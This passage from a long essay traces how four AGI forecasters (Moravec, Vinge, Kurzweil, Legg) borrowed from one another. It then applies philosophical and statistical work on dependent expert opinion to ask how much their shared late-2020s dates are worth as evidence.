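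By 1999 Kurzweil had narrowed his fifty-year range to one year, 2029. The structure of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* can explain that choice without any influence from Moravec's 2028 or Vinge's 2030. Its chapters on the future are called "2009", "2019", "2029" and "2099", so anything he expected to happen in the 2020s had to go into the chapter for 2029. The last digit of his date comes from the year the book was published, and if he had finished it two years later, his date might have been 2031. He later treated 2029 as a real deadline and bet money on it.

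The prologue of the same book contains another apparent sign of borrowing, a millionfold gap between computers and the brain, which Moravec also spoke of at this time. Kurzweil wrote that the most advanced computers were about a million times simpler than the brain, "give or take one or two orders of magnitude", and that their speed was doubling every twelve months. A millionfold gap takes 20 doublings to close, and 20 years from 1999 is 2019, the year in which he has a $1,000 computer match the brain. But the shared figure doesn't prove borrowing, because Kurzweil could have reached it on his own. In 1992 he had started from a neural chip about 150 million times too slow, and seven doublings by 1999 would have cut that gap by a factor of 128, to about 1.2 million.

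The history of computer prices is a stronger candidate. Moravec had published the steady curve that Vinge cited, and Kurzweil later drew a similar one that reached back to the early twentieth century. Moravec and Kurzweil both concluded that growth was speeding up and had reached a doubling every year by the late 1990s. Kurzweil probably found Moravec's work useful, as would anyone collecting prices for old machines in the 1990s. Even if he collected every figure himself, the two would still have been measuring the same machines, so it makes little difference here whether he copied.

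Direct contact between Kurzweil and Moravec is documented after 1999. In March 2001 Kurzweil's website republished the paper in which Moravec derives his brain estimate from the retina and says that "two or three decades more" would close the gap. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, thanks Moravec for reviewing the book's scientific content on AI and robotics. The acknowledgments of Kurzweil's 1999 book name neither Moravec nor Vinge. Kurzweil had published the 2029 date before any of the contact these documents record, so Moravec's review six years later may have improved the argument for the date but could not have produced it.

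Kurzweil took mainly the word "Singularity" from Vinge. According to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a magazine article, Kurzweil's 1999 book refers to the "Technological Singularity" in a single footnote. By 2005 the word was in the title of his new book, and his website carried Vinge's essay as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993). But Kurzweil used the word for something different from what Vinge meant, and put it in the 2040s. In the 2002 chat, Kurzweil said that he expected AI able to pass the Turing test by 2029, and that this would not yet be the Singularity. The host asked Vinge whether that fitted his ideas. Vinge replied only that there were "lots of different takes", and offered no date.

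Besides counting connections, Kurzweil's own main contribution was his plan to get the software by scanning the brain, whereas Moravec relied on trial and error. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the chapter on reverse-engineering the brain takes up about 60 pages, roughly twice as many as the chapter on hardware before it. The two forecasts are separate on software, because if brain scanning turned out to be no help, Kurzweil's reason for expecting the software by 2029 would fail but Moravec's would still hold.

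By this time the forecasters also had friends in common. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) lists everyone Hanson invited to debate Vinge's idea, partly on a mailing list for Extropians, enthusiasts for radical technological progress. The list includes Moravec, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, and the writers Max More and Damien Broderick. It does not include Kurzweil, but he thanked all five in his acknowledgments seven years later. People in a circle this small would have heard each other's dates whether or not they cited them, although an invitation does not show that anyone took part or changed his mind.

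### Kurzweil and Legg

Legg is the only one of the four who has said outright that another's book led him to his forecast, and he did so twice in 2023. TIME reported that he had made his prediction more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how he had arrived at his estimate so early, and Legg answered that he first formed these beliefs "around 2001", after reading the same book. He took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university and start a doctorate in AI in 2003.

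Reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001 does not fit Legg's earlier account of his prediction. At the end of 2009 he said he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, and a year later he called it his longest-running prediction, held since 1999. The book came out at the start of 1999, so it seems most likely that he read it that year and later misremembered the date, an easy mistake after two decades. But if he did read it in 2001, he already had his date, and Kurzweil only confirmed it.

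Legg's 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. In it he crows that the people who told him in 1990 that supercomputers could not keep growing exponentially for another decade were completely wrong. He was a teenager then, and Kurzweil's book came out nine years later. Legg told Patel that exponential growth in computing was the first of two points he had learned from the book, but by his own earlier account he was already arguing about it in 1990, apparently on the same side as Kurzweil. Kurzweil may have given him a timetable, or the confidence to act on it, but did not introduce him to the idea.

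Legg did not copy Kurzweil's year either. Kurzweil expected brain-level hardware in about 2020 and a machine that passes the Turing test by 2029. Legg's 2025 falls about halfway between them. It could be a compromise or just a round number, and he has never explained it. In 2005 the two men's dates were four years apart. They came within a year of each other in 2009 because Legg began to report a different statistic, the average of his probability curve, which was 2028.

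Later accounts have simplified this history. TIME took the 50% chance by 2028 that Legg gave in a 2011 interview and reported that he had "actually made this prediction" more than two decades earlier. Hartwich (2026), in *New Zealand ignores the Kiwi who saw the future coming*, writes that Legg has put the odds of AGI by 2028 at 50/50 since 2009 and has never changed the date. But the curve Legg described in 2009 passes 50% at about the end of 2026. These accounts make the resemblance to Kurzweil look closer and older than it was, as if Legg had already settled on 2028 when he finished the book in 1999.

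### Legg's reasons in 2009

In his post, Legg used a different argument from Moravec and Kurzweil, without estimating the brain's computing power or giving a date for hardware parity. He began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years, measured by LINPACK, a standard test in which a computer solves large systems of linear equations. He added two machines under construction and an IBM machine planned for 2019, and predicted about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. That hundredfold increase in under ten years requires a doubling at least every 18 months. Desktop machines were following, and two good graphics cards already delivered about 10^13 FLOPS.

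Unusually, Legg concluded from these figures that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore", so hardware no longer determined the date in his argument. The main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More computing power would help with that, both as a tool for the search and because it allows the algorithms to be less efficient.

Legg also used the graph to check Kurzweil's claim that computing power grows double-exponentially, meaning that the doubling time keeps getting shorter. He had always been a bit sceptical of this. After putting together his own data, he thought there was some evidence for it but doubted that the trend would last much longer. This is one of the few cases in which one of the four tested another's claim against data he had gathered himself.

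Legg looked to the brain for algorithms but did not rely on scanning it. He was then working among neuroscientists at University College London, who told him that the brain learns from reward by something very like temporal difference learning. In this method, which computer scientists had already developed, a learner improves its predictions of reward by comparing each one with the next. Leading experts assured Legg that they already had a pretty good idea of how the brain's reward learning system worked and would understand it within ten years.

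Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack", and expected no useful help with it from neuroscientists for at least five years. He thought the more detailed wiring diagrams that were coming would not be very enlightening by themselves, so he disagreed directly with Kurzweil's plan. He guessed instead that machine learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years.

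Two months before the post, Legg had made the same case to about fifty people in London. Wood (2009) describes Legg's last slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg supposed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach 10^15 FLOPS, and researchers would have powerful algorithms like deep belief networks and understand the brain's reward learning fairly well. Many groups would then build AGI designs modelled on the brain. Some would show promising results and get time on supercomputers of 10^18 FLOPS, which would give a program that might already be nearly human-level a thousand times more computing power. The nightmare was that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

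This is a real argument for AGI in the 2020s, and it depends little on Moravec's work on the retina or Kurzweil's count of connections. But most of it came after Legg had settled on his date. He wrote that he had learned more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before, and by then he had been predicting 2025 for a decade. The neuroscience could have changed his most likely year but didn't. That might mean it confirmed the old date, or that he judged the new evidence with the old date in mind. Guesses like "sometime in the next 10 years" are vague enough to be consistent with either explanation. The argument gives the date some new support, but less than if Legg had reached 2025 from neuroscience without already having that year in mind.

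### The account he gave in 2023

When Patel asked for his original reasoning, Legg gave a different explanation. He said Kurzweil's book had convinced him that computers would keep getting exponentially more powerful for decades and that the world's stock of data would also grow exponentially. This growth makes algorithms that can use more computing power and data increasingly valuable, so researchers have a strong reason to look for them. Better algorithms then make computers and data more valuable, which attracts investment and continues the loop. From these trends, he concluded that sometime in the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected that to be the first step toward AGI.

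Legg's explanation describes what happened well, which is a reason for caution. He gave it in the year after ChatGPT, in a conversation that had already touched on models trained on trillions of words. The 2009 post and Wood's account of the talk both set out Legg's reasons for expecting AGI in the 2020s, but neither mentions the growth of data. If the quantity of data had been one of the two main reasons for his forecast since about 2001, it is strange that he left it out when he spent two hours explaining the forecast.

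Still, parts of the 2023 account have earlier roots. Legg linked computing power to algorithms in his 2009 post, where he noted that graphics cards were speeding up the training of large deep belief networks about a hundredfold. Kurzweil came close to Legg's point about scalable algorithms in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the summary of its fourth chapter, he claimed that a surprisingly wide range of problems needs only "simple methods combined with heavy doses of computation". In his chapter for 2029, computers have read all the literature there is. A reader in 1999 could have combined these ideas into an argument about scale.

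Legg's own research had also prepared him to think about data. His doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had designed a theoretical general agent around an ideal sequence predictor. In his 2008 thesis, Legg suggested testing a machine's intelligence by having it fill in missing words in a text, which is very similar to how language models are trained. Legg told Patel that a good enough sequence predictor had always seemed to him to be most of the way to AGI.

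So the general idea is probably old, but Legg may well have added the threshold of one human lifetime of data in hindsight. A letter or blog post from around 2001 that mentioned training data would settle the question. Until someone finds one, it is better to treat the data argument as Legg's 2023 explanation of why his forecast did well than as the source of the forecast. His credit to Kurzweil is more reliable, because it makes him look less original and people rarely invent claims like that.

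### I. J. Good, and what he did not pass on

The later authors built on the work of the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge quotes the passage at length and says that Good captured the essence of the runaway. Hanson invited Good, then in his eighties, to the 1998 debate. Moravec's equations, in which faster computers produce the knowledge that makes computers faster, are a version of the same idea, though he named them after Vinge.

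Good also gave a date, thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Vinge quoted this too, seven years before the century ended, and gave a later window of his own. Good's followers shared his idea of an intelligence explosion, and with it his reason for caring about human-level machines, but they dropped his estimate of when to expect them, so they did not inherit the late-2020s dates from him.

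### The links, graded

In the table, "documented" means one of the people involved acknowledged the link in writing or in an interview. "Probable" means the timing and content fit but nobody has confirmed the link. "Unproven" means one man could have read the other's work, but there is no other evidence of a link.

| Link | What passed | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec to Vinge | The steady trend in hardware, as the basis of a forecast | Documented | Vinge cites *Mind Children* |
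| Moravec to Vinge | The window of 2005 to 2030 | Probable | Nearly matches the "ten to forty years" that Vinge quotes |
| Vinge to Moravec | Runaway progress after human-level AI, with no date | Documented | Moravec's equations of 1999 |
| Moravec to Kurzweil | Expert review of the 2005 book | Documented | Kurzweil's acknowledgments |
| Moravec to Kurzweil | The history of computer prices | Probable | Moravec published such a curve first |
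| Moravec to Kurzweil | The brain-compute estimate | Not adopted | Kurzweil had his own by 1992, about 200 times higher |
| Moravec or Vinge to Kurzweil | The year 2029 | Unproven | The ten-year steps of the 1999 book explain the exact year |
| Vinge to Kurzweil | The word "Singularity", with a new meaning and date | Documented | A footnote in 1999, the title in 2005 |
| Kurzweil to Legg | The expectation of AGI within a few decades | Documented, but only in 2023 | Legg's accounts to TIME and Patel |
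| Kurzweil to Legg | The argument from data and scalable algorithms | Probable in part | Hints in the 1999 book; no mention of data growth in Legg's 2009 post |
| Kurzweil to Legg | The years 2025 and 2028 | Unproven for 2025; 2028 is Legg's own | 2028 is the mean he calculated in 2009 |
| Moravec or Vinge to Legg, directly | A date or a method | Unproven | Legg credits only Kurzweil |
| Good to Vinge | The intelligence explosion, but not its date | Documented | Vinge quotes Good's article of 1965 |

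## How much is agreement worth when forecasters share a source?

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a man who is unsure when his train leaves and tries to confirm the time by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture comes from the same memory he is trying to check, so it can't confirm the time. Wittgenstein compared him to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that the news in it is true. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* pairs the example with the principle behind it, that justification "consists in appealing to something independent".

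Four copies of the same newspaper provide no more evidence than one. Four forecasts by people who read one another but also did some of their own thinking are presumably worth more than one independent forecast and less than four. Philosophers have tried to explain what determines how much they are worth, and statisticians have a formula for it.

### Leaders and followers

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree about a subject the novice can't judge. His main objection to counting how many other experts take each side is the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru has a thousand followers, a thousand and one people agree, but the novice has only one opinion to consider. Likewise, if four people tell you a rumour that they all picked up uncritically from the same place, you learn nothing from the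 last three.

The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they believe exactly what he believes. A novice who had met only a follower would therefore do as well to listen to him as to the guru. The follower's opinion adds nothing only when the novice has already counted the guru's.

Goldman proved this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim, for example that AGI will arrive by 2030. When a leader believes H and a follower agrees, the likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is the product of two factors:

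leader's factor = P(leader believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(leader believes H, if H is false)

follower's factor = P(follower agrees with the leader, if H is true) ÷ P(follower agrees with the leader, if H is false)

A blind follower always agrees, so his factor is 1 ÷ 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. A follower who agrees with the leader only 80% of the time also has a factor of 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.8) if he agrees just as often when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower adds support only if he is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong.

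Small differences between two dates do not show that the forecasters were independent. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a student called Chad who rolls a die before each exam question. On a six he writes the opposite of whatever his neighbour Beth wrote, and otherwise he copies her. Beth is good at logic, so Chad is right more often than not. But once we know Beth's answer, all we can learn from Chad's is how the die fell. The differences between the four dates may also be partly arbitrary. Kurzweil's 2029 probably ends in a 9 because his chapters move in ten-year steps, and Legg's 2025 may just be a round number.

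Two people can agree often and still be independent. If Beth and Chad work separately and each is right five times out of six, they will agree on at least two-thirds of the questions, because both tend to find the right answer. So the test for independence has to hold the truth fixed. Beth's and Chad's opinions about a hypothesis H are independent in the sense that matters if learning Beth's opinion doesn't change the chance that Chad shares it, both given that H is true and given that H is false. Their agreement then raises our confidence from 5/6, or 83%, to 25/26, or 96%.

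The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume this kind of independence unless there was reason to doubt it. Goldman thought this was the wrong default for two people in the same field, because a third expert has so often influenced them both. Goldman's view seems right for AI forecasting in the 1990s, when a few people were writing about the subject and reading each other's books.

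### What a follower can add

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions never add support. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, explain his argument with a weather forecast. Suppose several sensible people who know a meteorologist's record all repeat her forecast of a cold day. They can be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology themselves. They repeat her forecast because they know weather is her subject, and they wouldn't repeat her opinions about everything. So Coady thinks their agreement gives us some further reason to expect a cold day.

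In a related argument from 2013, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey distinguished people who parrot a source from people who depend on it autonomously, meaning they assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already know. Alves and Posselt adapt one of her cases to a food laboratory. Catarina tests a pizza and finds traces of gluten, but Daniel tests it and finds none. Their colleague Abigail has not tested the pizza, but she hears both explanations, knows Catarina's work and sides with her. Abigail's belief depends completely on Catarina's test, yet Lackey would count it as extra support because Abigail would have objected if something in Catarina's account had seemed wrong.

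Barnett accepts that such cases provide support but thinks the support comes from the checking, not the agreement. Suppose Chad looks into Beth's record, decides she is good at logic, and plans to copy her answers. If he then falls ill and misses the exam, his opinion of her still gives us a reason to trust her. We would have learned nothing more if he had turned up and copied as planned. Barnett therefore proposes asking how confidently we could have predicted the agreement beforehand. Chad's agreement is worth nothing if we were certain he would agree with Beth, but it can be worth a good deal if he might well have disagreed.

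Checking can be worth quite a lot even when it is imperfect. Suppose Chad starts from Beth's answer and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake. Beth is right in 10 cases out of 12. In the two cases where she is wrong, Chad corrects her once and agrees with her once. So they agree in 11 cases and are right in 10 of them, or 91%. This is about halfway between the 83% for Beth alone and the 96% for two people who work separately and agree.

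### The reader of a book

Legg drew on a book by Kurzweil, and Vinge drew on one by Moravec, but both were serious readers who did not simply repeat their sources. Barnett also gives an example of this kind, in which Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. In Barnett's view, how much Chad's agreement adds depends on how likely he was to be persuaded by a good argument and how likely he was to be persuaded by a bad one.

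Goldman's factor for the follower is the ratio of these two probabilities. For a reader with a 90% chance of accepting Kurzweil's timescale if it is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the second figure is 85%, the ratio is only 1.06.

The lower ratio is probably more accurate for a forecast thirty years ahead. A student who checks a logic proof can find the faulty line. A reader in 1999 could check Kurzweil's arithmetic and his prices for old computers, but not whether the trend would continue until 2029 or how long the software would take. A book that was wrong about those things could have seemed just as convincing. Many people also read Kurzweil's book, and those who found it unconvincing aren't among the four forecasters whose agreement impresses us now.

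Barnett also points out that we should test each opinion for dependence, rather than each person. Legg, for example, already believed in the exponential growth of supercomputers before he read Kurzweil, so his agreement about hardware adds little. But by 2009 he had checked one of Kurzweil's claims against his own data and rejected the plan to get the software from brain scans. He still agreed with Kurzweil that AGI would arrive in the 2020s, and that agreement deserves a bit more weight than the agreement of someone who accepted the whole book.

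Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades to show how widespread agreement can reflect little evidence. A cascade occurs when people decide one after another and can see what the others chose. Suppose the first two people each have private evidence for A and choose A. The third has evidence for B, but she reasons that two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so she also chooses A. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred people may therefore choose A on two people's evidence, although nobody has been lazy or irrational. The four forecasts also appeared one after another, in 1988, 1993, 1999 and 2009. There is no sign that any of the four men withheld a different date because of the earlier ones, but the published dates would look the same if one had.

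### The equivalent number of forecasts

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would carry as much information as a given set of dependent ones. In the simplest case, *n* equally accurate forecasts of the same quantity have errors that follow a bell curve, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The errors are unrelated at ρ = 0 and identical at ρ = 1.

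The formula comes from averaging. Call the variance of one forecast's error σ², where σ is its typical size. Averaging *n* independent forecasts cuts the variance to σ²/n, because some of them are too early and others too late. When the errors are correlated they cancel less well, and the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

An average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent forecasts:

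m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ but never passes it. The table gives the results for four forecasts, and for a case in which a single forecast is typically wrong by ten years.

| Error correlation ρ | Four forecasts are worth | Upper limit for any number of forecasts | Typical error of the average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | None | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 7.9 years |
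| 0.8 | About 1.2 | 1.25 | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) sets out to explain intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds so little.

Each forecast's error has a part that all the forecasters share and a part that belongs to one of them. Averaging more forecasts reduces the individual parts but not the shared part. ρ is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Suppose misjudging the price trend throws every date off by about ten years, and each man's brain estimate and software lag add a separate error of about five years. Squaring these errors gives variances of 100 and 25, so ρ is 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8. If the separate errors are also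 about ten years, ρ falls to 0.5.

A mediocre forecaster who uses a different method can be more useful than another good one who uses the same method. If one forecast has a typical error of ten years, adding an equally accurate forecast whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the first raises the equivalent number of independent forecasts from 1 to 1.11. Adding an independent forecast with a typical error of fifteen years instead, and giving it less weight, raises the number to 1.44, which is four times the gain.

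### What this does to a probability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and then learns of four forecasts that support it. Suppose also that each forecast, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. These numbers are only for illustration.

Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Each independent forecast doubles the odds, so four of them multiply the odds by 2⁴ = 16. This gives odds of 6.86, or a probability of 87%.

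If the forecasts are correlated, we replace the 4 in the exponent with the equivalent number. This substitution is exact in Clemen and Winkler's model when the forecasts are identical and we are comparing two possible dates, but here it is an approximation.

- With ρ = 0.5, the odds go up by a factor of 2^1.6, or 3.03, and the probability is 56.5%.
- With ρ = 0.8, the factor is 2^1.18, or 2.26, and the probability is 49%.
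- With a single forecast, or with four that share all their errors, the factor is 2 and the probability is 46%.

So someone who wrongly treats the forecasts as independent ends up at 87% when the right answer may be about 50%. Most of the rise from 30% to 87% comes from counting the same evidence more than once. The mistake is just as serious when the forecasts are more persuasive. If each has a likelihood ratio of 5, one forecast gives 68%, four at ρ = 0.8 give 74%, and four independent ones give 99.6%.

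Even with complete dependence, the probability stays at 46% rather than falling back to 30%, because the first forecast is as good as it was before. Learning that Legg got his timescale from Kurzweil gives no reason to think Kurzweil was wrong, though people sometimes treat it as an embarrassment for the timescale itself. It only means that Legg's agreement can't count as a full second piece of evidence. Independent repetition would not have changed whether the reasoning the men shared was good.

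### Choosing a value for ρ

Nobody can measure ρ for Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg, because measuring a correlation between errors requires many forecasts by the same people with known outcomes, as weather forecasters have. These four made only a handful of forecasts about one kind of event, so any value of ρ for them is a judgement. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that estimating skill and correlation from sparse data introduces errors of its own, and that this may be why simpler ways of combining forecasts often do better.

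Studies of other experts suggest that their estimates can be strongly correlated without any copying. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who estimated how many advertising pages it would sell each year. All of them worked from the same five pieces of information, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Researchers have also found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Where these figures compare forecasts rather than errors, they are not quite the ρ in the formula, because two good forecasters' estimates will be correlated simply because both track the truth.

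Broomell and Budescu built a model to find out where the correlation between experts' opinions comes from. In the model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of several cues, plus some random error. Their results suggest that correlation among the cues is central. If two experts share no cues and make no random errors, their opinions are still as strongly correlated as the cues are. The same could easily happen in AI forecasting. One person might study the density of chips, another the price of a personal computer, and a third the speed of the largest supercomputers. All three quantities depend on progress in the same chip factories, so the three sources would be less separate than they seem.

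A correlation of about 0.5 to 0.8 between the four men's errors seems reasonable. A value below 0.5 would mean that their individual errors mattered more than the shared ones, which is hard to believe when changing the doubling time from 12 months to 18 moves a date by ten years or more. A value close to 1 would be too high because they had real differences over software. With a correlation in this range, the four forecasts are worth about 1.2 to 1.6 independent ones.

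The formula also treats every pair of forecasters alike, although the only documented links run from Moravec to Vinge and from Kurzweil to Legg. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 within each of those two pairs and 0.5 between forecasters from different pairs. The average correlation is then 0.6, and the equivalent number of independent forecasters is 1.43.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes everyone is estimating the same quantity, whereas the four dates refer to different things. Suppose cheap enough hardware arrives in 2027 and AGI in 2045. Moravec's hardware date would be a year late and Kurzweil's date sixteen years early, and it isn't clear what correlating those errors would mean. There is also no reason to think the four were equally accurate.

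Leaving out Moravec's date because it concerns hardware changes the result little. The other three are worth 1.5 independent forecasts at ρ = 0.5 and 1.15 at ρ = 0.8, compared with 1.6 and 1.18 when his is included. When forecasts are this closely correlated, a fourth adds little. These figures are rough, but ρ would have to be much lower for the four dates to be worth nearly four independent forecasts.

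### Copied dates, shared premises and public data

"Not independent" covers several different situations, and a single value of ρ hides the differences between them.

Someone who copies a conclusion, as newspapers do when they repeat Legg's 2028 date, adds no evidence for it beyond whatever their opinion of the source is worth. Among the four forecasters, Vinge comes closest to doing this. His window probably drew partly on Moravec's range for hardware, though he had his own reasons for expecting superhuman intelligence.

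People who share a premise can still support one another on everything else. Their agreement adds nothing, however, when they share a method and apply it without error, as in Barnett's example of telling male chicks from female ones. Millions of people judge a chick by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time, and they never make a mistake in applying it. When they all agree that a certain chick is male, we should be 90% confident, as if we had asked only one of them. They may never have met or influenced each other, but if this chick's strut is misleading, they will all be wrong.

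A second forecaster can catch mistakes in how the first applied a method, but can't protect the conclusion if the method itself fails. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the growth of computing power leads to AGI on roughly the expected schedule and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that AGI arrives on time for some other reason. No number of forecasters applying the growth trend correctly can raise the probability of an on-time arrival above 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 73%. Only evidence about the trend itself, or about its connection with intelligence, can raise it further.

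Moravec and Kurzweil both assumed that a computer as powerful as a brain would soon be able to think like one, though they expected different delays. If someone showed that computing power has little to do with intelligence, both forecasts would fail, even though the two men had calculated the brain's power in different ways.

In the third situation, forecasters read the same *public data*. Anyone who collected computer prices from the 1950s to the 1990s would have found roughly the same curve, so Moravec and Kurzweil would have agreed about it even if neither had heard of the other. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a decision maker should combine expert opinions that overlap in this way. The difficulty is to count the shared facts only once while counting each expert's private knowledge in full.

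A second reading of the same data is worth more than a copied conclusion, because the second reader can find mistakes in the first reader's work. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who separately base their opinions on the same new book. If both accept its conclusion, a novice has more reason to believe it than if only one had read it. Kurzweil could have caught an error in Moravec's chart when he collected the prices again, and Legg could have caught an error in either man's when he plotted fifty years of supercomputers. So we can be fairly sure that computing power grew exponentially up to 2009. But forecasters needed to know whether it would keep growing, and three careful readings of past data are hardly better than one for predicting that.

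### Agreement that rules something out

Scientists often try to confirm a result by getting it in different ways, which philosophers call robustness analysis. The usual formal accounts explain its value through probabilistic independence, much as Goldman does. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, finds these accounts unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. On this view, a new method adds support if it can rule out some rival explanation of the results so far. Suppose a thermometer shows that a child has a fever. Reading it again rules out a misreading, but not a faulty thermometer. A different thermometer rules out the fault, even if both came from the same shop and are not independent in every respect.

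This approach suggests asking what else might explain the agreement between two forecasts, and whether the second forecast would have come out differently if that explanation were true. Those questions are more practical than estimating ρ to find how independent the forecasts are overall.

Climate science has the best-developed version of this problem. Research centres run dozens of climate models, and most of them agree on many things. But the centres borrow code from one another, so two models may share an ocean component, and their agreement cannot rule out a mistake in it. In *Climate Models and Robustness Analysis*, Harris and Frigg (2022) describe the core requirement as agreement across a "sufficiently diverse" set of models. In the second part of their review, they call the justification for inferences from such agreement a thorny issue.

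Other philosophers are more optimistic. Lloyd, in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, argues that agreement between climate models can confirm a result if the models are built differently and their assumptions have independent support. Winsberg, in *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, applies an explanatory account like Schupbach's and points out that climate scientists combine simulations with real-world data, which can each rule out different alternatives. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account is limited when the evidence comes only from models. That worry applies even more strongly to AI forecasts, because forecasters in 2009 had no earlier arrivals of AGI to check their models against, whereas climate modellers can check theirs against past temperatures.

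The agreement among the four dates rules out some alternative explanations and leaves others open. Kurzweil reached the same decade as Moravec from a separate count of neural connections and a very different number, so the late 2020s were not a quirk of Moravec's work on the retina.

Another possible explanation is that anyone would get this date by extending the 1990s trend in computing power per dollar until it reached some very large number. In that case, the hardware forecasts are like climate models that share an ocean component, and we would expect them to agree whether or not the trend led to AGI. Vinge's biological route and Legg's case for better algorithms offer slightly more support, since neither just extends that trend. However, Vinge gave no separate date for the biological route, and Legg worked out most of his argument after he had already chosen 2025.

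The four dates can't show whether the shared curve explains their agreement. If it does, other people who extended the same curve should also have arrived at dates in the late 2020s. If their dates varied widely, the method left a lot to individual choice, and these four must be close for some other reason, such as which forecasts people chose to remember.

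## Did everyone who used this method reach the late 2020s?

Not everyone did. At least eight other forecasts made between 1970 and 2015 relied wholly or partly on the growth of computing power, and their dates for human-level AI run from 1988 to 2040 or later. None of them singles out 2028, 2029 or 2030.

The handiest collection is AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Its compilers required a date and some substantial reasoning, which is a fairly low bar, and left out arguments that AI is impossible. The earliest entry, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), predicted an ultra-intelligent machine within a few decades. *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (Waltz, 1988) is by a computer scientist at Brandeis University and the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?*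 in 1997 and published it in 1998. The list also includes a forecast Dani Eder posted to an internet newsgroup, and analyses by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later criticised this way of forecasting; Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor; and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

In the table, Good's year and the dates for Eder, Yudkowsky, Hutter and Sutton come from AI Impacts' summaries. The rest come from the forecasters' own papers.

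| Forecaster | Year made | Date for hardware | Date for AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1970 | None given | 1993, give or take a decade | 23 |
| Moravec | 1978 | About 1988 | About 1988, if software keeps pace | 10 |
| Waltz | 1988 | 2012 for processing, 2017 for memory | "Well beyond 2017" | More than 29 |
| Eder | 1993 | None given | 2035 | 42 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | None given | Singularity in 2021 | 25 |
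| Bostrom | 1997 | 2004 to 2008, or 2015 to 2024 | Superintelligence plausible by about 2033 | Up to 36 |
| Hutter | 2012 | None given | Not much later than the 2030s | Up to about 30 |
| Sutton | 2015 | None given | 50% by 2040 | 25 |

### How the same method gives different dates

AI Impacts summarises Waltz as predicting the hardware for 2017 and AI perhaps twenty years later, in 2037. His essay is more pessimistic. He took a brain estimate from the computer scientist Jack Schwartz and calculated that $20 million worth of the fastest machines fell short of it by a factor of four million. If computers improved a thousandfold per decade, a $20 million machine would match the brain's processing power by 2012. Memory would take longer, because enough to match a brain would have cost about $20 trillion. That price was falling tenfold every five years, so it would take thirty years to reach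 $20 million.

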